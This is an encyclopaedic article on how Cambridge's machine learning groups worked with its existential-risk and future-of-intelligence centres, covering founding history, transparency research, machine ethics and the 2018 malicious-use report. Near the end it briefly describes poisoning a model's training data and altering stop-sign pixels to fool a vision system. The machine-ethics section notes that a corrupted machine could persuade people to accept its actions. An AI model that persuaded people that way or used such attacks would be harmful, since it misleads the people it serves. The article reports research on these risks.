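# Collaboration between Cambridge's machine learning groups and its centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence

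## The departments, the two centres and their founding, 2012–2016

Researchers in the University of Cambridge's machine learning groups and in two of its research centres have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The machine learning groups, in the Department of Engineering and the Department of Computer Science and Technology, design and analyse systems that learn from data. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016, have roots in philosophy and the humanities and study how such systems may affect the world. It is harder to tell whether the groups and centres have worked on safety together, because journalists often credit "Cambridge" without naming the department or centre. Title pages, participant lists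 and staff pages are better evidence of collaboration.

### What the two sides do

Most of Engineering's machine learning research takes place in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL). Its members use engineering methods to understand the brain and to build artificial learning systems, according to the University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory*. The machine learning group is strongest in Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to possible explanations of the data and revise them as evidence comes in. Others in the lab study human learning, using computational models and experiments with robots and virtual reality.

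The Department of Computer Science and Technology, long called the Computer Laboratory, has its own machine learning researchers. Sean Holden has taught the subject there since October 2002, and Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning.

CSER studies threats that could kill everyone or bring civilisation down. Its *About us* lists AI alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk. CFI studies only AI, but covers a wider range of questions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* lists topics from algorithmic transparency and automated warfare to consciousness, feminist AI and the consequences for democracy.

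Here, technical work means research that builds, tests or mathematically analyses AI systems. A typical Engineering grant, described in UKRI's *Machine Learning for Tomorrow*, responds to the criticism that current methods need huge, painstakingly curated datasets and yield systems that can do only one task, a problem that requires a better method. Governance work is research on the rules, institutions and norms under which people build and use AI. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI with leading governments, policymakers and companies to adopt measures of this kind. Faced with a medical system that sometimes fails, a technical researcher might try to make it flag the cases where it is unsure, while a governance researcher might ask who has to report the failures, and to whom. CFI also had projects with a strong technical side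 from early on, so the two kinds of work do not divide neatly by institution.

### CSER and its first advisers

The idea for CSER came out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher, was on his way to a conference dinner and shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price recalled in a University of Cambridge article that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that someone so well established in the industry thought this.

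The worry dated back to at least 1965, when the Cambridge-trained mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an intelligence explosion, because machine intelligence would then keep increasing itself. Price did not claim to know that this would happen, but he argued that nobody could rule the danger out, that the stakes were very high, and that serious academics avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction.

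Price, by then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written on catastrophic risk in *Our Final Century* (2003). Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture, and the three met and agreed to set up a centre. None of them was a machine learning researcher. Under Rees's influence, the centre's agenda soon expanded to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

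At first, their Cambridge advisers were not either. When the website went up in June 2012, under the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, it named three of them. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) lists them: David Cleevely of the Centre for Science and Policy, the philosopher Tim Crane and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. By December the list had grown to thirteen, and it survives in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2013), a repost of the project's page on an otherwise unreliable blog. One of the thirteen, Holden of the Computer Laboratory, came from a technical department, and nobody came from Engineering. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Sean B. Holden* independently confirms that he was an adviser. It describes his research as learning theory, Bayesian inference, quantum computation for machine learning and automated theorem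 proving, which are mainstream technical subjects not closely related to extinction risk.

The December 2012 list also includes Adrian Weller, as Director of Cambridge in America. He only later became a machine learning researcher in Engineering with a post at CFI.

The University's article described the advisers as luminaries in science, policy, law, risk and computing, but Holden was the only Cambridge academic among them from computing. More of the expertise in minds and machines came from outside Cambridge. The external advisers in December included Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, the computer scientist Dana Scott of Carnegie Mellon and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden of Sussex. By May 2014 the board also included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley (Moss, 2014).

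The founders had a reason for choosing this way, and it was not indifference to the engineers down the road. Price told Hebden that they had deliberately gone for extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Stephen Hawking, who joined the board in 2012, could do that for the project better than any lecturer in machine learning. But a board that lends its reputation does not necessarily do research together, and an adviser's name on a list is no evidence that he did any. Holden's seat shows at most that the Computer Laboratory knew of the project. (Neither he nor Weller appears on the advisory board in a staff list that CSER published more than a decade later.)

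The new centre's first research partner was the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group led by Nick Bostrom. Price approached the institute about raising money together after the centre's public launch in November 2012. According to a 2013 progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, they applied to the European Research Council in January 2013 for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its four principal investigators would have been the philosophers Price and Bostrom, the astronomer Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, none of whom was a machine learning researcher.

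Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who came from the Oxford institute, managed it and later became its executive director. Progress was slow, and in April 2015 Hebden found a network of people with funding for three postdocs but no physical home. The first postdoc started that September, so for its first three years CSER had hardly any researchers of its own to write papers with the engineers.

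### The Leverhulme grant and CFI

CFI started with far more money and with a machine learning professor near the top. On 3 December 2015 the University announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, to run for ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER with CRASSH's support. The new centre would nonetheless stand alone, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), while collaborating extensively with CSER. (Since November 2023 both have belonged to a single Cambridge institute.)

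Price became director, and his deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering, who led CBL's machine learning group. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) named both as the centre's leaders and listed the heads of its three partner sites, or "spokes": Bostrom at Oxford, Shanahan at Imperial and Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across disciplines and locations. The grant was £10 million over ten years, and £1 million a year shared among four universities would have been too little to fund a large technical laboratory in Cambridge.

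Ó hÉigeartaigh said the long-term safety of AI would be at the core of both CSER and CFI. He said CSER concentrated on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, and CFI would also address nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, along with philosophical questions about machines that might one day surpass people.

Ghahramani explained CFI's purpose in the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*. He said machines were approaching human ability at recognising images, translating languages and driving cars. "We need to understand where this is all leading", he said, and to ensure that research in machine intelligence continues to benefit humanity. CFI would draw on philosophy, computing and the social and cognitive sciences, and its members would both steer the technology and study its consequences. He was arguing for computer scientists to work with people from other disciplines,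 and did not commit the Engineering department to any particular research.

The centre opened in October 2016 with a speech by Hawking. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six of its first projects, taken from the centre's website. Two dealt with policy, one on responsible innovation and the other on the chances of regulating autonomous weapons. A third addressed the value alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. The other three covered the different kinds of intelligence, the status of AI systems as agents or persons, and how science and value bear on where intelligence is heading.

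Weller led a further project, on trust and transparency. When Price described the programme to fellow philosophers of science in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, it had ten projects, most with at least one postdoc. He singled out two subjects as strongly technical: how to align AI reliably with human values, and how to make machine learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable, so that people can understand their decisions. Projects on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI were mainly in the social sciences and humanities. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community. On paper, at least, CFI had made more room for technical work than CSER had at its founding.

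### Ghahramani as deputy director

Ghahramani's post as deputy director was the most senior link between the two sides in these years. The December 2015 announcement already gave him that title, and his group repeated the news the next month. The University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016) reported that he introduced Hawking's speech at the launch in October 2016.

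Five months later he took a second job, as Uber's chief scientist. Marinova (2017), in *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*, dates the promotion to March 2017. According to the University of Cambridge's *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert*, he was to join Uber at its head office in San Francisco and oversee its AI strategy and research laboratory. The timing was awkward for CFI, whose senior machine learning figure was taking a job in California just as the researchers he would work with were due to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the centre's research posts to begin in about April 2017.

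Ghahramani kept the title of deputy director. O'Reilly's *Zoubin Ghahramani* (2018), a speaker's biography for a conference in New York that spring, still lists it. His biographical note in *Introducing the Uber Research Publications Site* gives it alongside his Cambridge chair. An undated page of the Cambridge ELLIS unit, the local branch of a European machine learning network, also lists the title. In September 2020 he moved from Uber to Google, and Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020) quotes him on his "ongoing academic position", which could mean the chair alone. A later encyclopaedia entry, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, describes him in the past tense as "founding Deputy Director".

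He therefore held the post from at least December 2015 to spring 2018, nearly two and a half years. He may well have held it until 2020 or later, but there is no firm end date. Undated staff pages cannot establish one because they can be out of date. His biography on a University of Cambridge site, for example, still listed him at Uber after he had left.

What he did as deputy director after March 2017 is even less clear. The biographies give his title but describe no CFI project, paper or duty. His own biography comes in three lengths, and the longest doesn't mention CFI. It lists his research interests as Bayesian statistics, approximate inference, probabilistic programming and an "automatic statistician", with nothing on risk or governance. He may have advised Price privately or helped with appointments, which would leave few traces. Judging by the public evidence, though, the deputy directorship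 was little more than a formal connection after he joined Uber.

### Three kinds of link

As his case shows, it helps to distinguish three kinds of connection. Joint work is a publication with at least two Cambridge authors, one based in a technical department and another in a centre. A shared appointment means that one person holds posts in a technical department and a centre at the same time, as Ghahramani did. A shared programme is a research project, grant or course that a technical department and a centre run together. A programme run by CSER and CFI alone does not qualify, because both are centres.

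Joint work is the best evidence of a community. If a researcher with posts in both Engineering and CFI writes a paper alone, a count of affiliations would record a collaboration between the department and the centre, even if the two groups had never spoken to each other. When two people, one from each, write a paper together, they have to agree on a question worth asking and on what would count as an answer, and each stakes a reputation on the other's half of the argument. Afterwards, there are people on both sides who know each other's work, whereas a link that depends on one researcher with two posts may end when that researcher leaves.

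The ranking is not absolute. Someone with a position in both places can introduce colleagues, send students across and raise problems from one seminar in the other, and much of that never appears in a publication. Co-authorship can also involve little collaboration. On a report with two dozen authors, the two from Cambridge may have drafted separate chapters and hardly met. Repeated co-authorship by the same pair is stronger evidence of collaboration than either a dual affiliation or a single joint publication.

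## Transparency research under a shared appointment, from 2016

Adrian Weller's connection with CFI has lasted longer than Ghahramani's and has produced far more publications. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia, and held senior roles in finance. When CFI opened in October 2016, the University of Cambridge described him in a notice as an Executive Fellow at the centre and the leader of its Trust and Transparency project. He also had a post in Engineering, where he could put CFI's questions to colleagues who built machine learning systems.

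### Weller's posts

By August 2017 Weller's papers listed his affiliations as Engineering, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The host of his *Elson Ethics Lecture* (2018) at Windsor that September introduced him as a Senior Research Fellow in machine learning at both the University and CFI. A later CFI biography lists him as a Principal Research Fellow at Cambridge, Programme Director for AI at the Turing and Programme Director for Trust and Society at CFI.

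Three Cambridge websites still carried biographies of Adrian Weller in 2026. All three, including the Bennett School's *Dr Adrian Weller*, list him as a Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Turing. The other two, the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* and a shorter University of Cambridge page that was still up in July, also list him as head of the Trust and Society programme at CFI. None is dated, but the longest uses the past tense for his job as Programme Director for AI at the Turing, so someone had revised it, and he probably still holds all three posts. The same biography calls him an adviser to CSER, though he is not on its listed advisory board.

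### What it means to explain an output

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's details, and returns an output, such as a refusal. A large neural network uses so many learned numbers in this calculation that a person reading them would learn almost nothing about why the applicant was refused. An explanation gives the reasons in terms a person can understand. It can be global, covering how the whole system works, or local, covering a single output.

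In his Windsor lecture, Weller described two ways to explain how a model reaches its answers. Engineers can use only models simple enough to read, such as a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions. Or they can train the best complex model they can and interpret it with separate tools. The second approach gives up no accuracy, but the tools may explain the model incorrectly.

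Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, gave the example of a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in its test photographs. A tool that picked out the most influential parts of each picture suggested that the classifier might be relying on snow in the background. A developer who learns this knows not to trust the classifier with a husky in the snow.

It is much harder to say whether one explanation is better than another. Suppose that two tools each cut out the patch of a photograph that led a system to answer "beagle", and only one patch includes the dog's legs. Looking at the dog does not show which patch is the better explanation, because the system may not have used what a person would use. Weller left open the problem of how to measure an explanation's quality.

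### Who wants an explanation, and who gains from it

In 2019, Weller expanded the workshop paper into a book chapter, "Transparency: Motivations and Challenges". He started from the idea that people use the word "transparency" for several different needs. A developer wants to find and fix faults. A user wants a general sense of what the system will do in new circumstances, or wants to know why it turned down a particular application so they can challenge the decision. After a crash, an expert such as a regulator needs to go through the stored data step by step to work out who is liable. Others need to test a system against safety standards, and the wider public may want to overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown.

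The company that deploys a system may also explain a decision so that a customer stays comfortable, or give a reason for recommending a product so that the customer will buy it. In these cases the explanation is given to the customer but benefits the company. Weller thought the other uses of explanation were good for society as long as the explanation was faithful, conveying a true understanding and hiding nothing important. But a company can choose the one that suits it from many faithful explanations.

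An explanation can persuade people even if it tells them nothing. Weller cited a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. Their requests succeeded 60 per cent of the time when they gave no reason, 94 per cent when they said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent when they said only that they had to make copies. A bank could plausibly placate a rejected applicant with a similarly empty explanation.

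### When more information makes everyone worse off

Besides the fairly obvious danger of manipulation, Weller made the more surprising claim that giving everyone true information, with no intent to deceive, can leave them all worse off. He illustrated this with Braess's paradox, a result about road traffic, using numbers from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Frank Kelly.

Six cars must get from s to t, either through u or through v. The roads from s to u and from v to t are easily congested, and each takes 10 minutes for every car using it. (Minutes replace Kelly's abstract units of delay here.) The roads from u to t and from s to v are long, and each takes 50 minutes plus one for every car using it. The drivers split evenly, three each way, and everyone takes 10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because a driver who switched would take 10 × 4 + 50 + 4 = 94 minutes.

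Now the drivers learn of a link road from u to v, which had been there all along and takes 10 minutes plus one for each car. A driver who has been going through u can use it to avoid the long roads, which takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves two. But this puts a fourth car on the road from v to t, so the three drivers already going through v now take 53 + 40 = 93 minutes. One of them can save a minute by going through u and taking the link as well, for 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Each of the three routes now has two cars and takes 92 minutes, and no driver can improve on that by moving alone. All six journeys take nine minutes longer than they did before the drivers knew about the link.

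Kelly added a version in which roadworks delay drivers on the link road by 30 minutes half the time. Drivers who don't know whether the works are on expect an average delay of 15 minutes, so they avoid the link and always take 83 minutes. If they get accurate news each day, they take 83 minutes on days with roadworks and 92 minutes on days without. The average is 87.5 minutes, four and a half minutes longer than without the news.

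The arithmetic is correct and shows that more transparency does not always help. It is less clear how often AI systems create this problem. The drivers learned about a road, not about how a model reached its answer, and the harm depended on many people acting on the same information and slowing one another down. A bank does not create those conditions by telling one applicant why it refused a loan, but it might by publishing its whole scoring rule to thousands of people competing for a fixed number of loans.

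Weller also had more everyday worries. People who know all the details of a system can game it, and a company that must publish its code and data has less reason to develop them. Openness can also conflict with privacy. He pointed to a simulation by Hammond and Axelrod in which agents could see which of four tribes the others belonged to. Over many generations, nearly all of them came to cooperate with their own tribe and cheat the rest, so knowing who belonged to which group had led to discrimination.

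He also warned against treating transparency as an end rather than a means. If self-driving cars pass demanding tests and rarely crash, he argued, it may be right to allow them on the road before anyone fully understands them, because the effort spent explaining them could have gone into making them safer.

Several of these objections have become standard. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which covers large general-purpose models, lists gaming, privacy and commercial secrets among its limits, and adds that firms can use a show of openness to deflect scrutiny. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares common arguments against AI transparency with arguments in computer security, where experts have long debated whether it is safe to rely on attackers' ignorance of how a system works.

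### What organisations did with explanations

After Weller had set out who might want explanations, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined who was getting them. Weller was one of its ten authors, and it appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2020.

The team interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, in two groups. Fiddler Labs, one of the authors' employers, led about twenty hour-long interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools, and asked what they would want such tools for. The larger group consisted of about thirty people at about twenty organisations, whose interviews lasted from thirty minutes to two hours. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, academics and civil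 society together to agree on good practice. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised industry.

Most of the deployments they described served the engineers who had built the model, who used explanations to find bugs and to check the model before release. People affected by the model's decisions seldom saw the explanations. The paper's table of eight selected uses lists engineers as the audience in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

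The most common technique was feature importance, which scores each part of the input for its share in the output. Many organisations computed the scores as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In an invented example, a loan model's average score is 50. It gives 60 from the applicant's income alone, 54 from age alone, and 70 from both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Age gets 7 by the same method, and the two values add up to the 20-point difference between the average score and the applicant's. The number of combinations doubles with every feature. One data scientist in the study had sixty features, which have more than a billion billion combinations, so firms use approximations.

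A firm that explained credit models to lenders preferred Shapley values to LIME, a method that samples inputs near the case being explained and fits a simple model to the results. In the firm's experience, LIME gave counterintuitive explanations. Other researchers had traced LIME's fragility partly to the randomness of its sampling.

Another firm was training a system to recognise drivers' facial expressions, and used heatmaps to highlight the important parts of each image. These were useful for showing that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. However, an engineer can study heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames, and averaging them yields nothing meaningful.

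Counterfactual explanations appealed to several organisations because ordinary people can understand them. The method looks for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that another $5,000 of income would have secured the loan. The change may not be possible in real life, so one healthcare firm let experts limit what the method could suggest.

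Influence functions answer a different question: which examples in the training data did most to produce this output? Koh and Liang's formula for the influence of a training example z on a case x is

−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L measures the model's error, ∇L is the way that error shifts as the model's parameters change, and H is a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. The result estimates how the error on x would change if z counted for more in training. A model with a million parameters would need a table of a trillion entries. More than half of the organisations favoured this technique for the purpose, but only one had deployed it. That firm wanted to show drivers which past customers had shaped their insurance premium. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same freakish drivers, who influenced everybody's premium and resembled nobody.

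Bhatt and colleagues found a further obstacle, which relates to Weller's beagle example. Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it agreed with their own experts. Weller had argued two years earlier that this is the wrong test, because a model may be relying on something no expert would look at. An engineer looking for bugs can use a mismatch as a clue, but a customer can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault, which is a fair reason for firms to have kept explanations internal.

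The study is good evidence of how these tools fail in practice, but weaker evidence of how common each use was, because it gives no count behind its main finding and relies on organisations' accounts of their own conduct, largely from one membership body. The pattern also appears after 2019. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with people who build systems out of several cooperating language models. Some participants still thought of transparency as shared code that lets other developers reproduce a result, while others wanted it for audits or to win users' trust.

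### Machines that reason about ethics

Weller also worked with philosophers on *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether engineers should try to build machines that can reason about right and wrong.

They began by distinguishing two meanings of "ethical machine". A cash machine that does not cheat its users is ethically aligned, because its behaviour respects the interests and values of the people concerned, but it does no moral reasoning. A care robot has to solve an ethical problem if it must work out when a patient's health outweighs the patient's wish to be left alone. They defined machine ethics as the field that tries to give machines the capacity for such reasoning in order to improve their behaviour.

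Machines often don't need to reason about morality. If the only moral requirement for a factory system is that the machines stop when a person walks in, the designers can write that rule themselves, however complicated the system's processes are. Moral reasoning becomes useful when the possible situations are too varied for anyone to state a full rule in advance. In those cases, a machine that can give its reasons also fits better into human morality, in which people ask each other for justifications and demand apologies. Cave and colleagues contrasted a system that recommends patients for one cancer treatment, which doctors can judge by its results, with one that decides which patients a whole hospital should treat first. No single outcome measure can show whether the second system is doing well, so its reasons matter much more. This contrast also limits Weller's argument about self-driving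 cars, because testing can replace explanation only where people agree on what a good result is.

They also saw possible benefits for people. A moral reasoning program might help someone see that ordering steak is hard to reconcile with their commitment to fighting climate change, and writing theories in a form a computer could run would force philosophers to face the consequences of those theories.

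They set four risks against these hopes. A reasoning machine can go wrong through bad premises or bad training examples, and hackers or malicious designers can corrupt it. Here they drew on *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), in which the Bristol roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield argued that ethical robots have an inherent limitation. A corrupted machine that is good at moral explanation might talk people into accepting what it does.

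Disagreement about values creates another risk. Some moral dilemmas may have no correct answer, but a machine must still act, and one program running everywhere would spread its makers' answer to cultures that would have chosen differently. Machines might also acquire capacities, such as self-awareness, that give them a claim to moral consideration. People could then no longer treat them simply as tools or switch them off at will.

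The last risk is to human judgement. Automation hides people's incompetence, lets their skills decay through disuse, and then fails in the hard cases where somebody must take over. The paper cited Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Hospital staff who had left everyday ethical choices to a robot might be similarly unprepared to make the hardest ones at short notice.

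They concluded that the initial reasons to pursue machine ethics are good, but not enough unless researchers can manage the risks or regulators confine such machines to low-risk settings. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests of machines. Its argument depends on how much moral reasoning adds to ordinary safety constraints, and whether that gain outweighs the risk of a new kind of failure. They admitted that machines without ethical reasoning can also be corrupted, and that such reasoning might even make machines more resilient, so the first risk can't count decisively against the field without evidence about particular designs.

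### Trust, and later tests of transparency

By 2022 Weller and Umang Bhatt had moved from studying what explanations contain to studying how people behave when they get them. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reviewed research on people who work alongside AI. It described a range of user attitudes, from opposition, where people distrust an algorithm so much that they reject good advice, to loafing, where they follow it without thinking. The ideal, "algorithmic vigilance", is between the two and means relying on the machine while staying alert to its mistakes.

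They argued that transparency may help people find a middle ground between aversion to algorithms and too much enthusiasm for them, but that designers should not equate transparency with explaining the algorithm. It may be more useful to tell users how confident the system is and how well it has performed, or to shift tasks between person and machine as conditions change. They also expected that overcoming aversion would matter more in the long run than curbing enthusiasm.

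*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, published in October 2024, compared transparency with confidence information directly and found that only transparency made people's use of automation more accurate. Participants also gave higher trust ratings when transparency was high, but only if they had no confidence information. These results count directly against Zerilli and colleagues' suggestion about confidence, though they had offered it tentatively and one experiment cannot cover every kind of system.

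The assumption that aversion is the bigger problem also looks doubtful. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 experiment on checking AI suggestions, participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong answers. Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. At least in that task, loafing was more harmful than distrust. Weller and Bhatt have since studied loafing themselves, with Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*.

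Designers also cannot count on explanations to win trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports mixed results. In one study, graphics and text showing how a program reached its decisions raised trust. In another, on simulated military target detection, the degree of transparency made no significant difference. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at the fashion group Tapestry in which Kate Kellogg found that people do not always trust a model more when they can see how it works. Higher trust would prove little anyway. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes between whether a system deserves trust, whether people feel it, and whether they act on it. An explanation could make a user feel more trust without changing how likely they are to accept a bad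 loan decision.

### Who wrote the papers

The CFI name appears somewhere in all of this work, but it does not always mean that people from CFI took part. The clearest example is *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 conference paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues. Its subject sounds like CFI's. A self-driving car passes information through a chain of programs that detect objects, predict their movements and decide what to do, and an early mistake can affect the final decision. In one fatal crash, a car's vision system had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

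The paper proposed that every program in the chain should pass on its uncertainty along with its answer. For example, the vision system might miss the indicator of an oncoming car that is about to turn across the road. An ordinary system reports "no indicator" and the car drives on. A Bayesian system may make the same mistake, but it reports that it is unsure, so the next program allows for a possible turn and the car can act cautiously. One practical way to estimate this uncertainty is to run the network many times with different random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary.

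McAllister and six colleagues all gave the Department of Engineering as their address. CFI appears only in the acknowledgements, where Weller thanks the Leverhulme Trust for support through the centre. This was therefore an engineering paper for which CFI paid part of one author's costs. The other four papers are harder to classify.

| Paper | Cambridge authors and their bases | Joint work? |
|---|---|---|
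| McAllister and colleagues | Seven, all in Engineering | No |
| Weller on transparency | Weller alone, in Engineering and CFI | No, a shared appointment |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Bhatt and Weller, each listed under both the University and CFI | Only on paper |
| Cave and colleagues | Cave, Nyrup and Vold at CFI, with Weller | Yes |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Bhatt and Weller, with Zerilli as a CFI associate | Across disciplines, but not clearly across Cambridge |

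The machine ethics paper is the surest example of joint work, but its addresses make it look like the work of one centre. Its title page gives all four authors a CFI address and does not mention Engineering, although Weller had listed that department as his affiliation the year before. By contrast, the addresses on the interview study overstate the collaboration, because they include both CFI and the University. Both Cambridge authors were machine learning researchers with the same two affiliations, and much of the interviewing was done through Fiddler Labs and the Partnership on AI.

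John Zerilli is a philosopher, so the paper on trust brought two disciplines together. But his main post, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *John Zerilli*, is at Edinburgh, after a fellowship at Oxford, and he is an associate fellow at CFI. The paper was not his first collaboration with Weller, as they had already written a chapter on the technology for a 2020 legal textbook. Weller is also among the many names on a later policy report about computing power.

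Weller wrote the 2017 transparency paper alone, but in its acknowledgements he thanked Stephen Cave of CFI and Zoubin Ghahramani of Engineering for helpful discussions. He also credited Frank Kelly with pointing out the traffic example.

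## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) forecast how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm over the following years, and suggested ways to prepare. Shahar Avin, one of the two lead authors, worked at CSER. The centre worked with machine learning researchers and security specialists on the report, but almost all of them were based outside Cambridge.

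### From workshop to report

On 19 and 20 February 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford hosted a workshop on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the institute chaired it with Avin, and CSER and CFI helped to organise it. According to CSER, the organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Participants met under Chatham House rules, so they could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

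The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, which focused on neglected risks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed how attacks might happen, then how to defend against them. A smaller group stayed for the second day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical.

Brundage, Avin and others drafted the text from notes of these discussions and further research, then sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a post by three of the co-authors, describes almost a year of sustained work. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, funded part of the work. The report was published on 20 February 2018 and was about 100 pages long. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare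 for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. They acknowledged that they did not all agree. The agenda requested at the workshop appears mainly as a long appendix of open questions.

### Who took part from Cambridge

Four of the 26 authors worked at Cambridge: Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, SJ Beard and Haydn Belfield. All four listed CSER on the title page, Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed CFI, and none listed a technical department. The authors appear in order of contribution, with Avin second and the other three sixteenth to eighteenth.

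The Future of Humanity Institute had the largest group, with seven authors. Much of the technical experience came from OpenAI, which had three authors, and from Endgame, a security company whose staff had trained AI systems to get malicious software past detectors. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was at Stanford.

Cambridge's technical departments had one visible link to the report. Ross Anderson, professor of security engineering in the Computer Laboratory, studied how to build systems that keep working when somebody attacks them. He is on the list of 36 workshop participants, with only "University of Cambridge" after his name, and the authors thank him among the people who commented on drafts or talked to them about the subject. The appendix also cites an "Anderson, 2008" on tamper-proof chips. This is probably his textbook, *Security Engineering*, although the reference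 list has no entry for it. (The Anderson among the authors is Hyrum Anderson of Endgame.)

Because the meeting followed Chatham House rules, outsiders cannot know what Ross Anderson contributed. His attendance shows that the organisers knew whom to ask in the Computer Laboratory, and that he thought the subject worth travelling to Oxford for. But he did not sign the report, so it does not count as joint work between a centre and a technical department. The other participants with Cambridge connections were Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jaan Tallinn, all listed under CSER. Nobody came from Engineering, although CFI was one of the organisers and both its deputy director and the leader of its trust and transparency project had posts in that department.

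Press coverage was unclear about which part of Cambridge had contributed to the report. Vanian's *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2018) credited "Cambridge University" without naming a centre. E-Commerce Times' *AI’s Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report* placed CSER at Oxford and listed Cambridge as a separate sponsor. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that co-released the report, listed the University and CSER as two institutions in a short note. The University's own announcement credited only CSER, but a reader of the other accounts could easily have supposed that Cambridge's computer scientists had helped to write the report.

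### How AI changes threats

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between rival developers. They tried to derive the dangers from six properties of AI rather than collect alarming examples.

AI is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and bad ends. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help both attackers and defenders. AI systems are often efficient, doing a task more cheaply or quickly than a person, and scalable, so that adding computers or copies gets more of the same work done. They can exceed human ability, as they already did at chess and Go. They let people act anonymously and at a distance from their victims. The software spreads fast because researchers publish openly and others reproduce many new algorithms within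 days or weeks. AI systems can also be attacked themselves. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a car's vision system misidentifies it.

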